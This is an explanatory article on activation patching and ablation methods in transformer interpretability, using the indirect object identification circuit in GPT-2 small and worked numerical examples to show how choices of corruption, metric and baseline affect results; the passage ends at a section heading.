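# Activation patching and circuit ablation, and the independence they assume between components

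## Transformers, their components and the idea of a circuit

Activation patching and ablation are two ways to experiment on the parts of a trained neural network. In activation patching, a researcher replaces the numbers that one part computes on one input with the numbers the same part computed on another input. In ablation, the researcher removes a part's contribution by overwriting its output with something uninformative, such as its average. If the network's answer changes, the part mattered to the answer. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithms neural networks have learned. Researchers in this field use them to look for circuits, which are small sets of parts that together carry out some behaviour.

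Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, called an embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which has several attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). The model converts the resulting vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that will serve as the main example, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

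An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. It computes a vector called a query at the current position, and a vector called a key at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that key's position. This weight is how much the head "attends" to the position. The head then outputs the sum of a third set of vectors, the values, scaled by these weights. An MLP processes each position separately. It expands the vector there into a larger set of numbers (the neurons), applies a nonlinear function to each, and compresses the result back to the original size.

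Heads, MLPs and neurons are *components*, parts of the network whose output a researcher can replace. A component's *activation* is the vector it outputs on a given input.

### The residual stream and the routes around a component

No component in a transformer hands its output straight to the next one. Each adds its output to a running sum, the *residual stream*, and later components take their input from that sum. The picture comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and most circuit research since has adopted it. Counting layers from 0, as the literature does, the stream at any position of GPT-2 small ends up as

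final vector = embedding + (heads of layer 0) + (MLP 0) + … + (heads of layer 11) + (MLP 11)

Each head in a layer adds its own output to this sum. Textbooks usually stack the heads' results and multiply the stack by one large matrix, but splitting that matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its block and adding the products gives exactly the same output. Elhage and colleagues therefore call attention heads "independent and additive". This is true in the narrow sense that heads in the same layer do not receive each other's outputs, and their outputs add. But a head in layer 9 computes its output from a stream that already includes contributions from every component in layers 0 to 8.

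Layer normalisation slightly complicates the sum. The model rescales the stream before each attention layer and each MLP, and once more before the logits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the rescaling on a fixed input as a single number that reweights all contributions alike, which keeps the additive picture nearly intact. But that number depends on the whole stream, so replacing one component's output slightly changes the scaling of all the others.

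Because components only ever add to the stream, every one of them has a route around it. With two blocks f₁ and f₂ and a starting vector y₀, the output is

y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

With two blocks, information can skip both, pass through either one alone, or pass through both, which makes four routes. Each further block doubles the number of routes. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks if each layer's attention heads count as one block, so it has more than 16 million routes.

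Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, worked this out for image classifiers with the same additive design and then tested what it implies. Deleting one block should leave half the routes open. They deleted the 54 blocks of a trained network one at a time, and most deletions made no noticeable difference to accuracy. In VGG, an older design with a single route from input to output, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. The residual network still had an error rate of only about 0.2 after ten blocks were deleted.

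They concluded that the routes do not strongly depend on each other. That is a reasonable reading of how image classifiers respond to random deletions, but the formula above supports it less than it seems to. The block f₂ acts on the sum y₀ + f₁(y₀), and since f₂ is nonlinear, its output does not split into a share due to y₀ and a share due to f₁. The computations along the routes are therefore mixed, even though a diagram shows the routes as separate lines. Like those classifiers, a transformer language model with a missing component still runs and often still gives a sensible answer, which makes ablation a usable experiment. It also means that a small effect is weak evidence that the component was idle, since the information may have taken another route.

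### Nodes, edges and circuits

A model with this structure can be drawn as a graph in which the nodes are components and an edge runs from one node to another when the second reads what the first wrote. Since every component adds to a stream that all later layers use, each node has an edge to every node in the layers after it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) explain in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the choice between changing nodes and changing edges matters in an experiment, because changing a node alters what all later components receive, while changing an edge alters what only one of them receives.

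The researcher also has to choose how finely to divide the model into components. Published work has used whole layers, attention heads and MLPs, single neurons, and features that a separate procedure learns from the activations. Heads and MLPs are the most common choice.

Researchers use learned features because single neurons often make poor units of analysis. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron that responds to five different things connects to another that does the same, the single weight between them stands for 25 different relations. To find units that mix fewer meanings, researchers train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction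 can then serve as a node in a circuit.

A *circuit* is a subgraph, made up of some of the nodes or some of the edges between them, that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour. Olah and colleagues used the word for features and the weights that connect them. Later work on language models mostly uses it for heads and MLPs, which are coarser units. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. Under that definition, the circuit found depends partly on the researcher's choice of graph, edges and scoring method. They also warn against phrases like "the IOI circuit", which suggest that each task has only one circuit.

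### Interventions

A researcher who claims that a subgraph carries out a behaviour has to show that the behaviour depends on it. The usual method is an *intervention*, which sets an activation to a chosen value and recomputes everything downstream.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines interventions exactly. It treats the network as a set of variables, each with a function (its "mechanism") that computes it from the others. An intervention on a variable replaces its function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. A transformer's graph has no loops, so the altered network has exactly one outcome for each input. In practice, the researcher runs the model up to a chosen layer, such as layer 9, overwrites the output of one head, and lets the run continue. The computation before that point stays the same, and later components apply their original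 weights to new inputs.

Correlation can't show whether a model uses a component's output. Suppose two components, A and B, both output 1 when a name occurs twice in a sentence and 0 otherwise, and the model's score is 5A + 0B. A and B correlate equally well with the score over any collection of sentences. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, could detect the repeated name from either component without error. But when a name is repeated, setting A to 0 lowers the score by 5, while setting B to 0 has no effect because the model doesn't use the information in B. For this reason, Barez and colleagues don't count probing as mechanistic evidence unless an intervention supports it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that "causal" usually refers to this kind of counterfactual test when interpretability papers use it to describe their methods.

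Neural networks suit such tests unusually well because a researcher can read and overwrite any number in them exactly. Geiger and colleagues contrast them with brains, economies and the weather, where nobody can measure or set the small-scale variables precisely. It is harder to decide which numbers to overwrite, what to replace them with, and what to conclude from the change.

### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

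The prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object of the second clause, so the task of supplying her name is called *indirect object identification*, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated prompts of this kind from 15 sentence templates, filling in first names, places and objects at random and putting the two names in either order. A simple procedure solves all of them: find the two names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

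For comparison they used altered prompts with three different names, known as ABC prompts, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The grammar and the positions of the names stay the same, but no name repeats, so there is no longer a right answer. Any difference in a component's activation between the two prompts is related to which names they contain and whether one repeats.

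The usual score on the task is the *logit difference*, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, here Mary minus John. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averages 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the model on IOI. The accuracy is presumably lower because the logit difference compares only the two names and ignores any third word that the model scores above both.

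The measure has a property that makes it convenient for studying components. Each logit is, apart from the final rescaling, the dot product of the last vector in the residual stream with a fixed vector for that token. If u(Mary) and u(John) are those fixed vectors, then

logit difference ≈ (u(Mary) − u(John)) · (embedding + sum of all component outputs)

and the right-hand side splits into one term per component. Each term is that component's direct contribution to preferring Mary. It leaves out whatever the component does by changing the inputs of later ones, which for many components is most of what they do.

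Working backwards from the logits by intervention, Wang and colleagues arrived at a circuit of 26 of the 144 heads, which by their measure keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. They sorted the heads into seven groups, here in rough order from input to output:

- The two *previous token heads* copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it, "and".
- The three *duplicate token heads* act at the second "John", attend back to the first, and write into the stream where it stood.
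- The four *induction heads* also act at the second "John" but attend to the "and" that the previous token heads marked, and so deliver much the same signal by another route.
- The four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) carry this signal to the last position, where it steers the name mover heads away from "John".
- The three *name mover heads* attend from the last position to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
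- The two *negative name mover heads* also attend to names but push the output the other way, lowering the score of the name they attend to.
- The eight *backup name mover heads* do little of this in a normal run, and took over the copying when the researchers ablated the name mover heads.

The evidence for these labels is strongest for the name mover heads, which put an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. When Wang and colleagues simulated one of these heads attending fully to a name, that name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The evidence is weaker for the duplicate token and induction heads, for which they list checks they skipped for lack of time.

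Another test needs no intervention. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating Mary as well should make it err more often. When a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" was inserted, the model rated the wrong name more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect (0.4%). The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing any circuit.

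All 26 members of the circuit are attention heads. After some early trials, the researchers left the MLPs running throughout. In those trials, ablating the first MLP ruined performance, but the model still did the task well when any one of the other eleven was ablated. When they ablated all eleven together, the logit difference fell to −1.1, meaning that John's logit was now higher on average. Testing those MLPs only one at a time would have given little reason to think that the task needed them.

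What does a researcher learn by replacing components one at a time when the components work together? Does replacing them in groups answer the same question better, or does it answer a different one?

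## Activation patching step by step

Researchers usually patch components both individually and together, at different stages of a study. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an exploratory stage and a confirmatory stage. In the exploratory stage, researchers replace components one at a time to see which ones matter. In the confirmatory stage, they replace many at once to check a circuit they already suspect. The basic operation is the same at both stages.

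### Three runs and a score

Activation patching needs two prompts. The *clean* prompt makes the model produce the answer of interest, and the *corrupted* prompt is an altered version that no longer does. For IOI, the clean prompt could be the earlier sentence in which John buys flowers, where the answer is "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives a corrupted prompt where the answer is "John". The two prompts must have the same number of tokens so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

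Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the activations of the components under study.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored clean one.

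If the answer in the third run moves from "John" towards "Mary", the component carries information that distinguishes the two prompts, and the model uses it. To test all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the researcher repeats the third run once per head for each pair of prompts, then averages each head's results over many pairs.

The usual score places the third run on a scale between the other two:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

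Each term is the logit difference in that run. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Suppose the logit difference (Mary minus John) is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and −1.2 after patching one head. The score is (−1.2 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.3, so patching this head alone closes 30% of the gap. If patching another head gives −3.6, its score is −0.1. The negative name mover heads get negative scores like this. Scores can also be above 1. The score is unreliable when the clean and corrupted runs have nearly the same logit difference, because even a tiny change is then a large share of the gap.

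### Where the method came from

The reasoning behind activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference that splits the effect of a treatment into the part that runs through some intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. For example, a drug may affect recovery directly, and also by causing headaches that patients treat with aspirin, which itself affects recovery. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this method to gender bias in GPT-2, with neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables.

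After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was about 13.1. To find out how much of this change ran through a particular neuron, researchers kept "nurse" in the prompt and set only that neuron to the value it had taken for "man". They called the result the *indirect effect*, which is what activation patching measures. To measure the *direct effect*, they put "man" in the prompt and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. Anyone can run the same model on the same sentence under both conditions, whereas a medical researcher can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. In a test on sentences about people's occupations, intervening on ten of GPT-2 small's attention heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144.

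Other groups arrived at the same operation while working on different problems. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) called it an interchange intervention and used it on BERT, an earlier language model. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) describes their method as first assigning a meaning to a component, such as "this holds information about entailment", and then predicting from that meaning how a swap should change the output. In 2021, Geiger and others applied this to a harder inference task and looked for groups of inputs within which every swap had the predicted effect. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a version called causal tracing to find where GPT models store facts. It corrupts a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its subject. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in their work on IOI, and Goldowsky-Dill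 and colleagues generalised it. All these names are still in use, but Heimersheim and Nanda advise against "causal tracing" because some researchers mean only the version with noise and others mean any patch from a clean run into a corrupted one.

### Noising and denoising

The three runs above are an example of *denoising*, which puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to see what restores the behaviour. *Noising* puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour. In the invented example, noising the first head might lower the logit difference from 3 to 2.4, a loss of 10% of the gap, although denoising the same head restored 30%. The two figures need not agree, because the other components start from clean values in noising and from corrupted values in denoising.

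Heimersheim and Nanda interpret noising as a test of whether a component's clean activation is *necessary*, meaning that the behaviour breaks when that component alone loses it. They interpret denoising as a test of whether the activation is *sufficient*, meaning that restoring it in that component alone brings the behaviour back.

Their made-up example shows where the second reading can mislead. A two-layer model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising either word's embedding, the head or the neuron breaks the completion, but only denoising the neuron restores it. Restoring the head brings back "Nobel" but leaves "Peace" missing. Restoring the neuron works because its stored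 activation comes from a run in which the head had already copied "Nobel".

A "sufficient" activation may be one that sits late in the model and already contains the results of everything before it. For example, restoring the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer always gives a score of 1, which is uninformative. Heimersheim and Nanda say that successful denoising finds a *cross-section* of the circuit, a set of components through which all the relevant information passes, but doesn't identify what lies upstream. The activation is also sufficient only in combination with whatever the corrupted prompt preserves. If that prompt is another IOI sentence, the rest of the model's activations still favor predicting a name.

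A negative noising result is weaker evidence about necessity than a positive one, because the information may have taken another route or a later component may have compensated, as the backup name mover heads do. Noising works best when the model needs several components together, while denoising works best when any one of them is enough. A researcher who doesn't yet know which case applies has good reason to run both.

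Terms such as "sufficient" refer to different experiments when applied to a whole circuit. Barez and colleagues call a circuit sufficient if the behaviour survives noising every edge outside it, meaning that those edges carry corrupted activations.

### Nodes, edges and paths

Since a node patch reaches all later components, it can't show which of them changed the output. Narrower patches can.

Take the two-block network from the previous section again:

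y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀))

The output of f₁ appears twice, once directly in the final sum and once in the input of f₂. Patching f₁ as a *node* changes both occurrences, while patching an *edge* changes only one. With invented numbers again, suppose y₀ is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, f₁ doubles its input, and f₂ squares its input. The clean output is 1 + 2 + 3² = 12, and f₁ outputs 0 on the corrupted prompt.

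| Patch | What receives f₁'s corrupted value | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node f₁ | f₂ and the final sum | 1 + 0 + 1² | 2 |
| Edge from f₁ to f₂ | only f₂ | 1 + 2 + 1² | 4 |
| Edge from f₁ to the output | only the final sum | 1 + 0 + 3² | 10 |

The node patch lowers the output by 10. The edge patches show that 8 of this comes through f₂ and 2 directly from f₁. To patch an edge in a real transformer, the researcher subtracts the sender's clean output from the stream that one receiver reads, adds the sender's corrupted output, and leaves the stream unchanged for all other receivers.

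An edge patch controls only one step of the route. In a network with a third block, f₂'s altered output would affect f₃ as well as the final sum. A *path* patch specifies the whole route, so a researcher can test f₁ → f₂ → output while f₃ keeps receiving the clean outputs of both earlier blocks.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do this by rewriting the network as a tree. Wherever several later components read the same result, each gets its own copy, until there is one copy of the input for every path. The two-block network becomes

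y₂ = a + f₁(b) + f₂(c + f₁(d))

where a, b, c and d all equal y₀ in a normal run. Setting only d to the corrupted input changes the path through both blocks and leaves the other three alone. A researcher can then state a hypothesis as a list of important paths, feed the clean prompt to those and the corrupted prompt to all the rest, and see how far the output moves. If the hypothesis is right, it should hardly move. Vig and colleagues had worked the other way round, altering the components they thought important and looking for a large effect.

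They tried this on induction heads, which continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", for example, they help the model predict "athan". The standard explanation makes three claims: an induction head's keys depend on an earlier head that copies information about the previous token, its queries come straight from the token embeddings, and so do its values. They tested these claims on a two-layer model without MLPs, using 100,000 text excerpts. A score of 100% means that the listed paths reproduce the model's loss on every example, and 0% means that the explanation does no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter. The claims scored between 49% and 64% when tested separately, but only 28.2% when combined. Adding further paths raised this to 73.5%. Some of the added paths carried information about several recent tokens, and others contributed to one head's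 tendency to repeat any word that had already occurred. Patching the heads as nodes could have shown that they mattered, but not that the standard explanation of their inputs was so incomplete.

Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look alike under node patching. In one, component A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B receives A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse patches, such as the whole residual stream at one layer, and testing paths last because there are so many.

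### The corrupted prompt decides what can show up

If a component outputs the same activation on both prompts, swapping the activations changes nothing, however much the model relies on that component. Patching therefore traces only the difference between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark. Patching from an Italian translation finds components that deal with the language, which may have nothing to do with where the Colosseum is. Neither experiment would detect a component that encodes that the sentence is about a location, because all three prompts are about locations.

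The IOI sentence allows several corruptions, each of which traces something else. The clean order of names is John, Mary, John.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What the patch traces |
|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | Which name is the indirect object, but not its position, which stays second |
| John, Mary, Alice | What is specific to IOI, such as the fact that a name repeats |
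| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Everything that depends on the names |

Zhang and Nanda show that this choice can change which heads an experiment finds. When they corrupted the second "John", every version of their experiment missed at least two of the three name mover heads. When they left the second "John" alone and replaced the first "John" and "Mary" with random names, most versions found all three, but none found any S-inhibition heads. The earlier account of the circuit suggests why the S-inhibition heads were missed. They steer the name mover heads away from "John", which can't help much if "Mary" is no longer in the text to be copied. Someone who had run only one of these experiments could have missed part of the circuit without knowing it.

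For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest using narrow changes while exploring, to help identify what each component tracks, and a wide range of changes when confirming a circuit. Even then, the result applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

### Noise or a second prompt

Meng and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the subject, with a spread three times that of the token embeddings. This has the practical advantage of needing no second prompt. *Token replacement* instead swaps the subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. Zhang and Nanda ran both methods on the same tasks.

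The first was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. They built 145 pairs of prompts, on which the model gave the right answer an average probability of 49%. They then restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, in line with Meng and colleagues' claim that MLPs in this region retrieve facts. With token replacement, the peak was barely visible. Across the different numbers of layers they restored together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement. When they restored layers singly, the peak was weak or absent under both methods. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, token replacement gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four.

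They then patched each head of GPT-2 small on 500 IOI prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by probability, token replacement detected three of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the three name mover heads, while noise detected two S-inhibition heads and no name mover heads. Noise also made head 0.10 (layer 0, head 10) look harmful, although it is a duplicate token head that helps with the task.

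Under token replacement, the name mover heads behaved as they do on clean prompts, with the names exchanged. Under noise, they gave the two names similar attention (26% and 21%) instead of putting more than half on the correct one. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought back the entire logit difference after token replacement (a score of 1.04) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda tentatively conclude that noise puts the model into states unlike those it reaches on ordinary text, so its usual mechanisms stop working. They recommend token replacement wherever a suitable second prompt exists.

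Their results on another task support the same conclusion. In this task, GPT-2 small should continue "The war lasted from the year 1745 to 17" with a number above 45. With logit difference as the metric, the two methods agreed on three heads and disagreed on seven. More thorough studies of the task had already identified four of the five heads that token replacement found.

Part of the gap may have a less worrying cause, since noise removes more information. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", with numbers from 0 to 100, to GPT-2 small. The model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. Corrupting the input to head 5.6 with noise lowered this to 82.5%, while patching in the head's activation from a prompt with a different number left it at 88.0%. They speculate that the head helps to recognise that the token *is* a number. If so,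 both results are correct, because noise tests the effect of removing that fact, while the swap only tests the effect of changing which number it is.

Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that noise had largely gone out of use. They add that its success depends heavily on the amount, and that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer. Barez and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that replacement activations usually come from a corrupted run, though some studies use zeros or averages instead.

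### Probability or logit difference

The researcher also has to choose what to measure in the three runs. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability can hide components that work against the right answer. In their corrupted IOI runs with token replacement, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so on average no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A head counted as harmful only if its effect was below −0.027, so head 11.10, one of the two negative name mover heads, went undetected with an effect of −0.022. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and measuring probability missed both negative heads. Logit difference has no floor at zero, and it detected both heads in each experiment.

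The measure can also change where an effect seems to be. Meng and colleagues proposed that the model processes a fact mainly at the last token of the subject. Using token replacement, Zhang and Nanda found that the effect at that token was 4.33 times the effect at the subject's middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Using noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect when measured by logit difference.

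Heimersheim and Nanda trace such disagreements to the way a transformer builds its output. Components add to the logits, and probability rises exponentially with the logits. A component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components have already contributed. Accuracy is worse for exploring because it changes only when an answer crosses a threshold, so all the credit may go to the component that pushed it across. Another option, KL divergence, compares the model's whole output distribution before and after the patch, so it includes every deviation, helpful or harmful, and many of these have nothing to do with the task.

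They trust logit difference most, because it ignores components that raise both names equally and is close to a sum of contributions. But a patch can improve the logit difference without restoring anything. In the invented example at the start, the logit difference was 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that damaged the model until it had no preference between the names would bring the difference to 0 and give a score of 0.5. Looking at the two logits separately shows whether "Mary" has gone up, since a fall in "John" alone can give the same score.

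## What to put in place of a removed activation

Activation patching takes its replacement value from a second prompt, so it measures the effect of changing one specific thing into another. Ablation addresses the broader question of how well the model does without the information a component supplies. A transformer can't leave a component's output blank, because later components read a sum that includes it, and omitting a term from a sum is the same as setting it to zero. Anyone who ablates a component therefore has to choose a value to put in its place, called the *baseline*.

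A(x) is the component's activation on the prompt x. X′ is a prompt drawn at random from a reference set, E[…] is the average over that set, ε is random noise, and π(x) is x with something specific changed.

| Baseline | Value in place of A(x) | What it deletes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Everything the component writes | Nothing |
| Gaussian noise | A(x + ε) | Part of the information about x, more with stronger noise | The rest of that information |
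| Mean | E[A(X′)] | What varies over the reference prompts | What is constant over them |
| Resampled | A(X′) | What sets x apart from the other reference prompts | What they all share, with details of X′ added |
| Counterfactual | A(π(x)) | What differs between x and π(x) | What x and π(x) share |
| Optimal constant | the constant with the lowest expected loss | What varies with x | Whatever fixed value helps the model most |

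*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines noise ablation as in the table, with the noise added to the input. Researchers can also add the noise directly to the activation, which gives A(x) + ε. Noising uses the counterfactual baseline.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation *total* if the replacement value is statistically independent of the prompt, and *partial* if it isn't. Zero, mean, resampled and optimal values give total ablations. Noise and counterfactual values give partial ablations, because A(x + ε) and A(π(x)) still depend on the prompt x. A counterfactual prompt usually differs from the original in only a few tokens, so the replacement value keeps a good deal of information about the original.

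That overlap also makes counterfactual values hard to obtain for many tasks. Li and Janson give the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts everything after it by one position, so patching activations from the second prompt into the first would put the activation for "a" in the position of "city", and the activation for "city" in the position of "in".

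### Why zero is an arbitrary value

Setting a component's output to zero can make a model's predictions much worse even when that output carries almost no information about the prompt, because the model may depend on the output being far from zero. Suppose that one direction in the residual stream always has a value z between 19 and 21, and that a later neuron computes max(0, z − 15). In normal runs the neuron outputs between 4 and 6. Because z barely changes from one prompt to the next, it carries almost no information about the prompt, and the neuron uses it as a constant offset, or *bias*. Setting z to 0 makes the neuron output 0, and the predictions may get much worse, which could be mistaken for evidence that the direction carries important information. Setting z to its average of 20 would keep the neuron's output at 5, within its normal range.

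Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe this problem and avoid it by replacing the part of the vector along one direction with its average:

x′ = x + P(x̄ − x)

Here x is the model's internal vector, x̄ is its mean over a dataset, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the chosen direction. The ablation changes x only along that direction.

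Belrose and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in the *logit lens*, a technique that converts the residual stream in the middle of a model directly into logits. This amounts to zeroing the output of every later layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average prediction obtained this way differed from the full model's by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence for most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differed by only 0.0068 bits. They reduced the error by adding a learned constant and multiplying by a learned matrix, so the improvement can't be attributed to the constant alone.

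Zeroing can also be nearly harmless. In an experiment that removed the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, only removing the first layer had much effect on how well the model predicted text. The effect of removing any other layer was barely perceptible.

Training with *dropout* can also give zero a meaning. Dropout randomly sets activations to zero during training, so later components learn to treat zero as missing information. Zero has no such meaning in a network trained without dropout. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also rewards a network for spreading the same computation over many components, which makes it harder to tie a behaviour to a few of them.

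### What goes into the mean

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results on IOI, so they used mean ablation instead. Mean ablation removes the information that varies across the reference prompts and keeps what is constant. For example, if a head's output encodes "this is a name, and the name is Mary", averaging over prompts with many different names removes "Mary" but keeps "this is a name".

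The reference prompts therefore determine what the ablation can remove. A component might output 1 at a name that has occurred before and 0 at any other name. In IOI prompts, the second "John" always repeats the first, so the component always outputs 1 there and its mean is also 1. Replacing its output with that mean would change nothing, even if the model depended entirely on this signal. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over ABC prompts, in which all three names differ, so the mean is 0 and the ablation removes the signal.

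They also averaged separately at each token position. Suppose a head outputs 4 at the last of ten positions and 0 at the other nine, on every prompt. Replacing each output with the mean for its position changes nothing, which is correct because the head carries no information about the prompt. Replacing them all with a single mean over all positions, 0.4, changes the head's output at every position.

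The 15 IOI templates differ in structure, so the fifth token may be a verb in one and a name in another. Averaging over all of them would blend these roles and damage grammatical information unrelated to the task, so Wang and colleagues computed a separate mean for each template. By Li and Janson's definition, this makes the ablation slightly partial, because the replacement value depends on the prompt's template. Wang and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to remove the information about names and repetition but keep the grammar.

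The number of prompts in the average matters too. The mean of n activations contains one nth of each, so a mean over two prompts still contains half of each prompt's activation. Li and Janson used 20,000 prompts and computed a mean for each position, but their IOI prompts varied in length. If one prompt is longer than all the others, the mean at its last position is that prompt's own activation. To prevent this, they pooled all positions from the length of the shortest prompt onwards into one average.

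Making the mean as neutral as possible can't settle all of these choices. In the example of the repeated name, the ABC mean of 0 is the value the component gives when no name repeats, so using it sends later components a definite signal that no name repeats, which contradicts the prompt.

### Averaging activations or averaging effects

Mean and resample ablation can give opposite answers about whether a component matters, even though the mean is the average of the values that resampling draws from. Suppose a component outputs +1 on half of the prompts and −1 on the other half, and the next step squares this output, so the result is always 1 in normal runs. Mean ablation replaces the component's output with 0, which changes the result to 0 on every prompt. Resampling replaces it with either +1 or −1, so the result is still 1.

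McGrath and colleagues explain the difference as a matter of when the averaging happens. Mean ablation averages the activations and runs the model once on the result. Resampling runs the model on many different activations and averages the effects. If f is everything the model does after the component, then

mean ablation gives f(E[A])

resample ablation gives E[f(A)]

and these are equal for every distribution of activations only if f is linear, apart from an added constant. In the example, resampling correctly shows that the model doesn't use the sign, the only thing about the component that varies. Mean ablation shows something else that is also true: the model needs an input of size 1 here. But a researcher who reads the drop from 1 to 0 as lost information about the prompt would be wrong.

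Now suppose that the next step passes the component's output on unchanged, where +1 supports one answer and −1 the other. Mean ablation always gives 0, which favours neither answer, while resampling gives the correct value half the time and the opposite value the other half. On a measure such as the logit difference, the right answer's lead falls from 1 to an average of 0 under both methods. But mean ablation is off by 1 every time, so its average squared error is 1, while resampling is off by 0 or 2 equally often, so its average squared error is 2. Resampling has exactly twice the average squared error of mean ablation whenever the next step is linear, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw. Half of resampling's squared error then comes from inserting wrong values.

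McGrath and colleagues consider resampling "probably the most principled" choice, because the component actually produces each replacement value on some other prompt, though that value may not fit what the other components hold at that moment. Resampling is also noisy. When they replaced each layer's output in a 7-billion-parameter model with values from 15 alternative prompts, the layer's own contribution to the predicted token fell to about zero on average, but the individual replacements varied so much that a single draw would have been a poor guide.

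A resampled prompt also affects the result more when it differs widely from the original. Li and Janson searched for circuits on IOI and on the task in which GPT-2 small completes a span of years. The year prompts share one template, so a resampled prompt differs only in the noun and the digits. The IOI prompts have many templates, so "Friends Alice and Bob found a bone at the store" might receive activations from "Then, Charlie and David had a long argument". With mean ablation, the loss of the best circuit they found was 0.033 on the year task and 0.264 on IOI, 8 times as high. With resampling, it was 0.056 and 1.779, about 32 times as high. They attribute the high loss from resampling on IOI to the mismatch between the sentences.

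### Deleting information without inserting any

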